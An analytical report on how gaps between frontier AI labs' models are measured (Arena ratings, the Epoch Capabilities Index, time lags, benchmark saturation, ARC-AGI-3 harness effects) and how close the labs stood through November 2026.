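# Are the leading AI models converging in capability? The evidence on gaps between frontier labs, their causes and their consequences

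## What does it mean for frontier models to converge, and how is a gap measured?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached by a given date. Only a few companies, known as labs, train such models. The main American ones are OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta (Muse). The strongest Chinese developers are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). They release many of their models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. OpenAI was well ahead in early 2023, but the lead has changed hands many times since, and people now often say that the leading models are converging.

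Whether the leading models are converging depends heavily on how the gap is measured. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded places at the top several times since early 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have never been less than four months behind (its data include models from December 2025). The two organisations looked at much the same models, but Stanford HAI measured the gap in rating points based on people's votes, while Epoch measured it in months based on test results.

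### Level, profile and lag

People who say that models are converging may mean that the models perform at a similar overall level. They can measure this with the score gap, the difference between two models' results on one test or index at one date. Stanford HAI mostly uses the term in this sense. In its 2025 report, the best models from the top four labs spanned about 97 points on a popular rating scale, and in March 2026 they spanned fewer than 25.

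Convergence can also mean that models have similar capability profiles, so that they are good and bad at the same things. Two models can have the same general ability but quite different profiles. On Epoch AI's general index, in data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, nearly a tie. Yet *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a survey of language-model progress, puts Fable 5 at 80.0% and Sol at 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming in large existing codebases, while Sol leads on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. The survey concludes that which model leads now depends on the task. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) studies profiles separately from general ability. It represents each developer by its highest-rated model and compares only the "residualized" scores,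 the pattern of strengths left after general ability is removed. It measures how alike two patterns are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they match exactly and −1 when they are opposites, and compares the results with what chance would produce if the capabilities were shuffled among the developers. The study rightly treats whether the frontier is getting more crowded as a separate question.

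The remaining meaning concerns a follower's lag, the time between the leader reaching some level of capability and the follower reaching it. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two kinds. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the level of the follower's best model today. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to match the leader's best model today. Only the backward-looking lag can be calculated from existing data, so most published lags are of that kind, although people usually care about the forward-looking one.

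Backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ a lot. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both for China around the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 was about 5.3 months behind the American frontier by the backward-looking measure. The forward-looking lag was eleven months, because on the existing trend Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, until March 2027. This second figure is much less reliable because it depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and on the Chinese trend continuing.

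Lags are also hard to measure because labs release models every few weeks or months and no two models score exactly the same. Kimi K3 scored between two earlier OpenAI models, so scaling01 put its lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months, depending on which of the two it was compared with. Fitting smooth trend lines to both countries' models gave 6.1 months. *How far behind are open models?* uses another convention. When an open model closes a gap, the paper records the full length of that gap at the open model's release date. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is therefore recorded at ten months, although it was less than ten months behind. The convention is defensible because it keeps recent estimates comparable with old ones, but it measures a different quantity from scaling01's lag.

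### What an Arena rating measures

The rating scale in Stanford HAI's comparison comes from the Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by LMSYS, the research group that started the site, explains that the difference between two models' ratings should predict how often one beats the other. Chess federations rate players on the same principle, but they update ratings after every game and give recent games more weight because players improve and decline. A released model mostly stays the same, so the ranking code published by LMArena, the site's present operator, can treat all the votes together, using the Bradley-Terry statistical model.

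The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a single strength. If A's rating exceeds B's by d points, then, leaving ties aside,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When d = 0, the win probability is one half. A difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated model. The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Two models that have never been matched directly can still be compared through other models. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C, then A should beat B about 64% of the time, B should beat C equally often, and A should beat C about 76% of the time.

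Take the top of the Arena in March 2026, where Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481. The difference is 22, so the exponent is −22/400 = −0.055, ten to that power is 0.88, and 1/1.88 is 53%. The same sum for some other gaps that Stanford HAI reports gives this:

| Comparison | Difference in points | Expected win rate of the leader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over Google, early 2023 | 205 | 76% |
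| Best US over DeepSeek-R1, February 2025 | 5 | 51% |
| Best US over best Chinese model, March 2026 | 39 | 56% |
| Anthropic over OpenAI, March 2026 | 22 | 53% |

LMArena's ratings imply that a voter in early 2023 would have preferred OpenAI's model to Google's about three times in four, while a voter in March 2026 would have split almost evenly between Anthropic's and OpenAI's. This is convergence in level, but only as measured by the preferences of the people who vote, on the questions they bring. Because each model has a single rating, one that people love for code and dislike for prose gets a middling score that hides the difference. The ratings are also estimates. LMArena publishes a confidence interval and a range of possible ranks beside each score, and a lead of a few points can easily fall within that uncertainty.

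Stanford HAI also expresses these gaps as percentages, and this is a mistake. It gives the American lead of 39 points over China as 2.7%, which is what one gets by dividing 39 by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. But only differences enter the formula above, so the votes cannot say where zero should be, and somebody has to choose. In LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* the operator describes its choice: it multiplies the fitted values by 400 and adds 1,000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". Take that 1,000 away again and the two models have 503 and 464 points, and the American lead is 8.4%. Add 10,000 to the published ratings and it is 0.3%. In every case the American model should win 56% of the votes. (There is not even a right number to divide by. Stanford HAI gives one and the same 49-point lead of closed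 over open-weight models as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, apparently because it divided once by the higher rating and once by the lower.)

It may still be fair to call a 56–44 contest nearly even, but that judgment has to be based on the win rate, because "2.7%" makes the gap look several times smaller than it does in the votes.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Most other measures of capability start from benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks with a score from 0 to 100%. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of skill and difficulty, and hardly any model has been tested on all of them. One remedy is to average the scores from a chosen set of benchmarks, as the company Artificial Analysis does in its Intelligence Index, with weights set by hand. scaling01 objects that 58% of the weight went to agent tasks and short coding problems in July 2026, and that the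 average ignores how hard each test is. The measured gap depends on which index is used. Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind the American frontier on the Intelligence Index, compared with the 5.3 months mentioned earlier, which scaling01 took from Epoch's index.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It borrows from item response theory, the branch of statistics that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Every model has one unknown number, its ability C. Every benchmark has two, a difficulty D, which is the ability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope a, which is how steeply scores rise around that point. Then

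expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is nearly the Arena formula, except that it matches a model against a benchmark instead of another model. Epoch fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It infers which of two benchmarks is harder from the scores of models that took both, so nobody has to decide this beforehand. The procedure doesn't use release dates or training compute.

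Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 140 and slope 0.2 (invented values). A model with ability 140 should score 50%, one with 150 should score 88%, and one with 160 should score 98%. Ten more points of ability add 38 percentage points to the score in the middle of the test's range but only ten near the top. Two models' scores on a single benchmark can therefore converge just because both models answer nearly every question correctly, which is called saturation, while the difference in their ability stays the same. A combined index is meant to correct for this, provided it includes some tests that are still hard.

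Like the Arena scale, the ECI has no natural zero. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It warns that only differences between scores are meaningful, not absolute values. In theory, a ten-point gap is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete with a 50% success rate, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Task length here means the time a human would need to do the work. If that rule still holds, which is not certain, a model eight points ahead can complete tasks about three times as long.

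A single score for general ability doesn't show how a model's ability varies by field, and a highly specialised model can score low on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) while being excellent in its own field. Epoch therefore also computes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160.

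Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with nearly every score. To calculate it, Epoch draws a new dataset at random from its benchmark results, with some results appearing more than once and others not at all, then refits the whole index. It repeats this many times (500 in its September 2026 analysis), and the interval covers the middle 90% of the resulting scores. In the data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), so the order of the two is uncertain. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition.

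Two models can differ in capability even if their intervals overlap. A redraw that happens to drop a hard test can shift both models' scores at once, so the difference between them may be known more precisely than either score. Estimating that difference requires comparing the two models within each redraw. The intervals also do not account for bias that runs through the data, for instance if a developer has trained its models with the public benchmarks in mind.

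Old scores can also change because the index fits all the results jointly. A new model or benchmark can alter the estimated difficulty of existing tests, and therefore the estimated ability of models whose own results are unchanged. In Epoch AI's data from late May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, a gap of 2.7 points. By 1 September, their scores were 161.7 and 154.6, a gap of 7.1, although both models had been on the market since the spring or earlier. Measuring whether a gap has grown therefore requires taking the scores for both dates from the same edition of the index.

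### Turning points into months

Dividing a score gap by the rate at which the frontier is improving converts it into a time lag, and that rate has changed. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the record-setting ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet in April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then (90% interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points a year afterward (13 to 18).

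At the old pace of 8.3 points a year, a follower eight points behind the leader lagged by about twelve months. At the new pace of 15.5 points a year, the same gap is a lag of about six months. If the follower's gap had instead grown from eight points to twelve over the same period, it would have fallen further behind in capability, but its lag would still have shrunk from twelve months to about nine. The exact figures depend on how one draws the trend. Epoch AI later separated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from earlier ones. It found a pace of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for earlier ones, which makes an eight-point gap a lag of about seven months at the first pace and sixteen at the second.

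Between 2024 and 2026, China's score gap with the frontier grew while its time lag shrank. DeepSeek-V2 was the best Chinese model in Epoch's September 2026 table when it came out in May 2024. It scored 124.6, three points behind the leader, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, at 127.6. But OpenAI had first passed DeepSeek-V2's score with the original GPT-4 in March 2023, almost fourteen months earlier. Two years after DeepSeek-V2, Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max with a score of 153.6, when the leader had 161.7. The gap had grown to about eight points, but the lag had fallen to a little over five months, since the frontier had passed 153.6 in December 2025. The 2024 lag is sensitive to small changes in score, though. The frontier had hardly moved for a year, so two more points for DeepSeek-V2, well within its margin of error, would have cut its lag to a few months.

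Whether to measure the gap in performance or in time depends on the purpose. Somebody choosing a model today wants to know how much worse the follower is, not how long ago the leader had an equivalent model. Somebody worried about a dangerous capability wants to know how long only one lab will have it. The time lag is the better guide to that, though strictly the forward-looking lag is the relevant one.

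Published lags can also differ from the result of simple division. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by eight ECI points and by four months, where the arithmetic above would suggest six. The reported lag is shorter because Epoch treats an open model as having plausibly caught up once the leading model is not significantly better. It compared the two models within each of the redrawn datasets and considered this condition met if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of them. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the most recent date whose leading model it had caught up with by this standard. The four months are the average of these daily lags.

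That is a lenient test. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 points in the edition Epoch used. Gemini 3 Pro, which had taken the lead on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so on the central estimates Kimi K2.6 was still below it and five months behind. But if Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro in just one redraw out of twenty, the lag would be counted from 11 December, when GPT-5.2 Pro became the next leader, and would be a little over four months. Epoch notes that its average lag rises from four months to six if the open model's central estimate must be higher than the leader's. Eight points at 15.5 points a year also comes to six months. The two-month difference is thus an allowance for measurement error that always favours the follower.

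## How close are the leading labs' best models?

On the Arena, the leading labs' models have drawn much closer since 2023. Early that year, OpenAI's best model had a rating of 1,322 and Google's had 1,117, a gap of 205 points. The top four labs were within about 97 points of each other in Stanford HAI's 2025 report and within 22 in March 2026. The expected win rate of the highest-rated model over the lowest-rated one fell from 76% to 64% and then to 53%. The 2023 gap covers only two labs, and including more could only have widened it, so the gap has narrowed by at least this much.

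In the March 2026 result, only four labs were within 25 points of each other, though press reports have often said six. The six labs in the comparison spanned 79 points, so the first would have beaten the sixth about 61% of the time. A year earlier, the fourth lab was about 79 points behind the first.

### Who has led, and for how long

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for as long as four months. Epoch AI counts 17 new leaders between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

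Seven weeks is how long a model stays in front, though, and a lab often replaces its own model at the top. In Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, nine of the 17 changes passed the lead from one lab to another:

| Lab in front | Took the lead | Days in front | Margin over previous leader (points) | Models that led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | n/a | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | 0.3 | Claude 3 Opus |
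| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | 1.1 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | 1.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 | 6.6 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 | 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | 2.4 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | 2.8 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | 2.0 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
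| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 84 by 1 September | 0.8 | Claude Fable 5 |

In the other eight changes, a new OpenAI model overtook an older one. From the end of GPT-4's long lead to 1 September 2026, OpenAI led for 668 days out of 915, Anthropic for 208 and Google for 39. xAI and Meta never led. Epoch's analysis of lead times implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro was released six days earlier than we assume here, which would move six days from OpenAI to Google.

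When the lead passed from one lab to another, the margin was also usually very narrow. In eight of the nine cases, the plausible ranges of the old and new leaders' scores overlapped. The exception was in September 2024, when o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, went 6.6 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch counts any rise in the top central estimate as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would have lasted moderately longer if it required statistical significance.

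The margins are so small that the order can change when Epoch refits the index, even if no lab has released a new model. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch had Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160, which gave Anthropic its first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the edition that Epoch AI used for its analysis of lead times, also with data to June, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.3 to 161.0. By September Fable 5 was ahead again, by 162.5 to 161.7. The lead-time and September editions both give 17 leaders after GPT-4, but the match is somewhat coincidental, because the seventeenth leader in the September edition is Fable 5, which the earlier edition cannot include.

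### How far behind the other labs are

The next table shows how many ECI points each lab's best model is behind the best model from any lab on the same date. These gaps measure how close the labs are better than a count of lead changes does, because a lab can lose the lead by half a point or by ten. All the scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 edition, so later refits don't distort the comparison.

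| Points behind the leader | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 5.1 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Google | 9.3 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| xAI | no score | 11.9 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | 12.6 | 13.7 | 22.0 | 7.3 |

OpenAI led every other lab by at least five points at the end of 2023 and again at the end of 2024. Google had come within two points by the end of 2025, and by September 2026 less than a point separated Anthropic and OpenAI. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five labs was then 7.3 points, the smallest on any of the four dates. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, that is a little over six months of progress.

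The labs' models have converged in level, but not smoothly. Google fell more than three points further behind the leader in the first eight months of 2026. Meta came within about a point of the leader in July 2024, with Llama 3.1-405B, then fell far behind until it released Muse Spark in April 2026. The third-placed lab was 5.4 points behind the leader in September 2026, compared with 5.1 at the end of 2025. The recent convergence happened between the top two labs and at the back of the group.

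The scores themselves, with their 90% intervals, show how much of this is certain:

| Lab | Best model, end of May 2026 | ECI (90% interval) | Best model, 1 September 2026 | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 (155.6–159.8) | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) |
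| Meta | Muse Spark | 152.6 (150.7–156.6) | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 152.1 (149.3–154.1) | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) |

Two models' intervals can overlap even when one model is probably better. At the end of May, OpenAI's interval started at 159.0 and Anthropic's ended at 159.8, so the two overlapped slightly. But Anthropic's model would have been better only if its true score was near the top of its range and OpenAI's was near the bottom. If the errors in the two scores are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the chance that OpenAI's model was better is about 96%. The September intervals also overlap, but the same calculation gives only a 61% chance that Anthropic's Fable 5 was better than GPT-5.5 Pro. Any error that the two scores share would make both leads somewhat more certain.

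Fable 5's interval lies entirely above those of Meta and xAI, so on these benchmarks both labs were almost certainly behind in September. Google's interval slightly overlaps Fable 5's, but the same calculation gives only about a 1% chance that Gemini 3.7 Flash was the better model. That comparison is a little unfair to Google, because Flash is its line of smaller models and its newest Pro model in the table dates from February.

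### The standing in November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI were still the top two labs at the end of November, though Google had briefly been ahead of both. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is the clearest record of these months. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it scored 64.9, nearly five points more than any other lab's best model (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Much of the difference between this result and Epoch's near tie in the same month comes from which OpenAI model each organisation compared with Fable 5. Artificial Analysis named GPT-5.5 as the closest rival, whereas second place on Epoch's index went to GPT-5.5 Pro, a separate and higher-scoring version. On the September ECI scores, Fable 5 leads the ordinary GPT-5.5 by 3.8 points.

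Anthropic's lead on the Intelligence Index soon shrank. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), Fable 5 scored 60 in mid-July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57. (Fable 5 had dropped from 64.9, apparently because the index had changed.) xAI had 54, and Meta and the Chinese lab Z.ai each had 51. Until June only Anthropic and OpenAI had released a model that scored 51 or above. By mid-July six labs had, but Google was not among them. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put the two labs level, though Astra cost about 40% as much per task.

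Then Google went from outside the top six to first place in just over three months. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, an article in the trade publication PYMNTS, reported Google's claim that the model topped the Intelligence Index with 59 points. Anthropic overtook Google in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 according to PYMNTS. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Artificial Analysis placed it second. A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which was only slightly better than Carbon.

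Even Fable 5.2's lead depends on its effort setting. Developers let users choose how much effort a model puts into a task, and higher settings cost more. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index only at its maximum setting. At the next setting down, which he considers more reasonable, it ties with its rivals at 62.

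OpenAI and Anthropic are level on the ECI. In November, newspapers and newsletters gave each lab a model score of 174, often without naming the scale. In *AI*, a newsletter post comparing the two companies, Parekh (2026) identifies the scale as Epoch's index and gives "about 174" for each company's best public model. thezvi likewise reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on the index. Both are second-hand accounts of Epoch's results, and a tie between two rounded scores could hide a difference of up to a point. If the intervals are still about three points either way, as they were in September, a difference that small would not be enough to rank one model above the other.

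A score of 174 is high but plausible. Epoch AI's trend line, extended from the September data, gives 168.6 for late November, with a 90% range of 165 to 175 for the next record-setting model. Both labs would be about five points above the trend, near the top of that range. They would have gained more than eleven points since June, roughly twice the usual pace, although some of that gain may come from refitting the index.

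Which model leads depends on the test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* collects figures that accompanied the release of Fable 5.2. On FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Carbon led with 53.9%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 51.4% and Astra with 41.4%. A week later OpenAI published its own comparison, in which GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which another model was used in place of Fable. Comparisons that each company publishes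 at its own launch are a poor basis for an overall ranking.

Meta's and xAI's positions in November are harder to estimate. In September, their August models were six to seven points behind the leader on the ECI. Meta's November release, Muse Ember, is not evidence of how capable its best model is, since PYMNTS describes it as a cheap model for repetitive tasks that a bigger model has planned. Unless one of the two labs has released something much stronger since August, both have probably fallen further behind, because the leaders' scores have risen so fast.

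### Models missing from the rankings

Public rankings compare the models that labs have released, which may be months older than their best models. On 7 April 2026, Meta's best model in Epoch's table was still Llama 4 Maverick, which was a year old and 25.5 points behind the leader. The next day Meta released Muse Spark, which was six points behind. Meta had made this progress over months, but the rankings could not include it until the release, so for most of that time the public gap greatly overstated how far behind Meta was.

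Between releases, a lab's measured lag grows by one month every month. Google set a record in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro. By the end of May 2026, its best public model had a score that OpenAI had passed on 11 December 2025, so Google's lag was more than five months. Some of that lag may have been a real loss of ground and some a gap in Google's release schedule, but it is impossible to separate the two from the scores alone.

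Several labs have also deliberately held finished or nearly finished models back. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not make it generally available. The first model of that class that anyone could use was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and then shelved it, as Reuters reported at the end of September. Customers got the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol but had to wait for GPT-6.2 before there was a new Astra. Also in October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that it had not released, according to The Next Web. (The reasons for such delays belong to a later section.)

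Outsiders can rarely score unreleased models. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks before it gives a model a general score, and few people outside the lab can run a model before its release. An early version of Mythos Preview and Google DeepMind's unreleased AI Co-Mathematician both appear without scores in the June edition of Epoch AI's data. According to the article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, nobody could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced together with Fable 5, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

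The public ranking probably reflects Mythos 5's capability closely, since Fable 5 uses the same underlying model with extra safeguards. When a question touches on risky subjects such as cyberattacks or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 can answer in Fable 5's place. Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Opus 4.8 was four points behind Fable 5 on the July version of that index, so if the difference on these tasks was typical, the substitutions lowered Fable 5's score by only about a third of a point. The score would have dropped far more if Artificial Analysis had counted each refusal as a failure.

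Release dates matter more, because the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year, or about 1.2 a month. A lab that holds a model back for two months therefore loses about 2.3 points in the public ranking. That delay would account for most of GPT-5.5 Pro's 2.7-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro in the late-May edition of Epoch's data. On the revised scores, 2.3 points is more than half of OpenAI's four-point lead over Anthropic at the end of May and three times Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in September.

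This could well have changed the order for Anthropic in spring 2026. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April, Anthropic's best model with a score was 5.8 points behind it. If Mythos Preview was already about as capable as Fable 5, then Anthropic had the strongest model any lab had disclosed, about two months before it took the lead on the ECI. That is a big assumption, because Anthropic may have improved the model considerably between April and June.

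Holding models back distorts the measured gap between labs mainly when one lab waits longer than another. If every lab kept its best model private for the same two months, all the scores would be too low by about the same amount and the differences would hardly change. But nobody outside the labs knows how long each is waiting at any given time.

A chart published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives one recent indication of how far ahead an unreleased model can be. It shows the loss of the company's models, a measure of how well they predict the next piece of text, before any training in specific skills. Lower loss means better prediction. Parekh reads values from the chart of about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased internal model. By these readings, the internal model's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is larger than GPT-6.2 Astra's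 lead over GPT-6 Astra. The loss can't be converted into ECI points, and it leaves out gains from reasoning at length before answering. It also can't show whether OpenAI's unreleased models are ahead of Anthropic's, because each lab calculates loss on its own data.

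## Can the tests tell the leading models apart?

Most of the gaps described so far are differences between test scores, and saturation can make two models look closer together than they are. So can a test that is too hard for both. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives the size of the effect. Suppose one model is one logit better than another. A logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so an advantage of one logit multiplies those odds by about 2.7. The advantage is the same in every row of this table, and only the difficulty of the test changes:

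| Where the two models fall on the test | Weaker model | Stronger model | Score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of its range | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| Near its top | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| Near its bottom | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1 |

Someone who saw only the second or third row would call the models nearly equal.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Stanford HAI's 2025 report put the best American model 17.5 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one at the end of 2023 and only 0.3 points ahead a year later. The leading models scored around 90% by then, and scores that high certainly understate differences in ability, but this can't explain most of the narrowing. If the leader scores 90%, a model one logit weaker still scores 77%. A gap of 0.3 points at that level is about 0.03 logits. A one-logit gap would shrink to 0.3 points only if the leader scored about 99.8%.

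Chinese models did catch up at answering exam questions of this kind, whether by understanding them or by having seen them before. The result is much weaker evidence about general capability. On MMMU, a harder exam that includes images, the American model was still 8.1 points ahead in the same report. And in September 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning models opened the widest lead that any lab had taken from another on the ECI. An exam on which ordinary models already answered nine questions in ten correctly could measure little of that improvement.

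### ARC-AGI-3, from one end of the scale to the other

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games. The official score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a human:

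score on a level = (human's actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 100%

A model that needs the same number of actions as the human gets 100% for the level, one that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs four times as many gets 6%. Squaring the ratio puts the scores of inefficient models close together near zero. The human standard is also demanding, because it is set by the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48%.

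These are some of the official results from 2026, all with ARC Prize's standard software:

| Date | Model | Lab | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 0.37% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.26% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.25% |
| March | Grok 4.20 | xAI | 0.00% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.2% |
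| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% |

In March the labs looked equal because all their models scored close to zero. If the logistic formula applied exactly, Gemini's 0.37% and Claude's 0.25% would be 0.4 logits apart, the same distance as between 50% and 60%. The formula applies only loosely, because the score measures efficiency rather than the share of correct answers. At scores this low, solving one more level could also change the ranking. The March results therefore don't show whether the four labs' models were equally good at learning new games, or which was ahead. The next models also scored too low to help much. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

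In March, Anthropic and OpenAI were a hundredth of a point apart, but by the end of July Anthropic led by 22 points. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) credits Anthropic's new model with strong logical reasoning. But much of Anthropic's lead came from the harness, the software that controls what a model can see, remember and do during a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, which is called compaction. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

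The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two figures come from different games. Opus 5 was scored on games that ARC Prize does not publish, which seem to be harder. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones. Reducing 38.3% in the same proportion gives about 22%, and making the adjustment in logits gives about 26%. Sol would then still have been behind Opus 5, but by about five to eight points instead of the 22 points implied by its 7.8% score. This is a rough estimate, and it does not account for any gain Opus 5 might have made with settings chosen by Anthropic.

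The remaining lead may also have been specific to this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public and could have trained it on similar games, although there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. It did well on a puzzle with familiar mechanics but scored below the older Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre.

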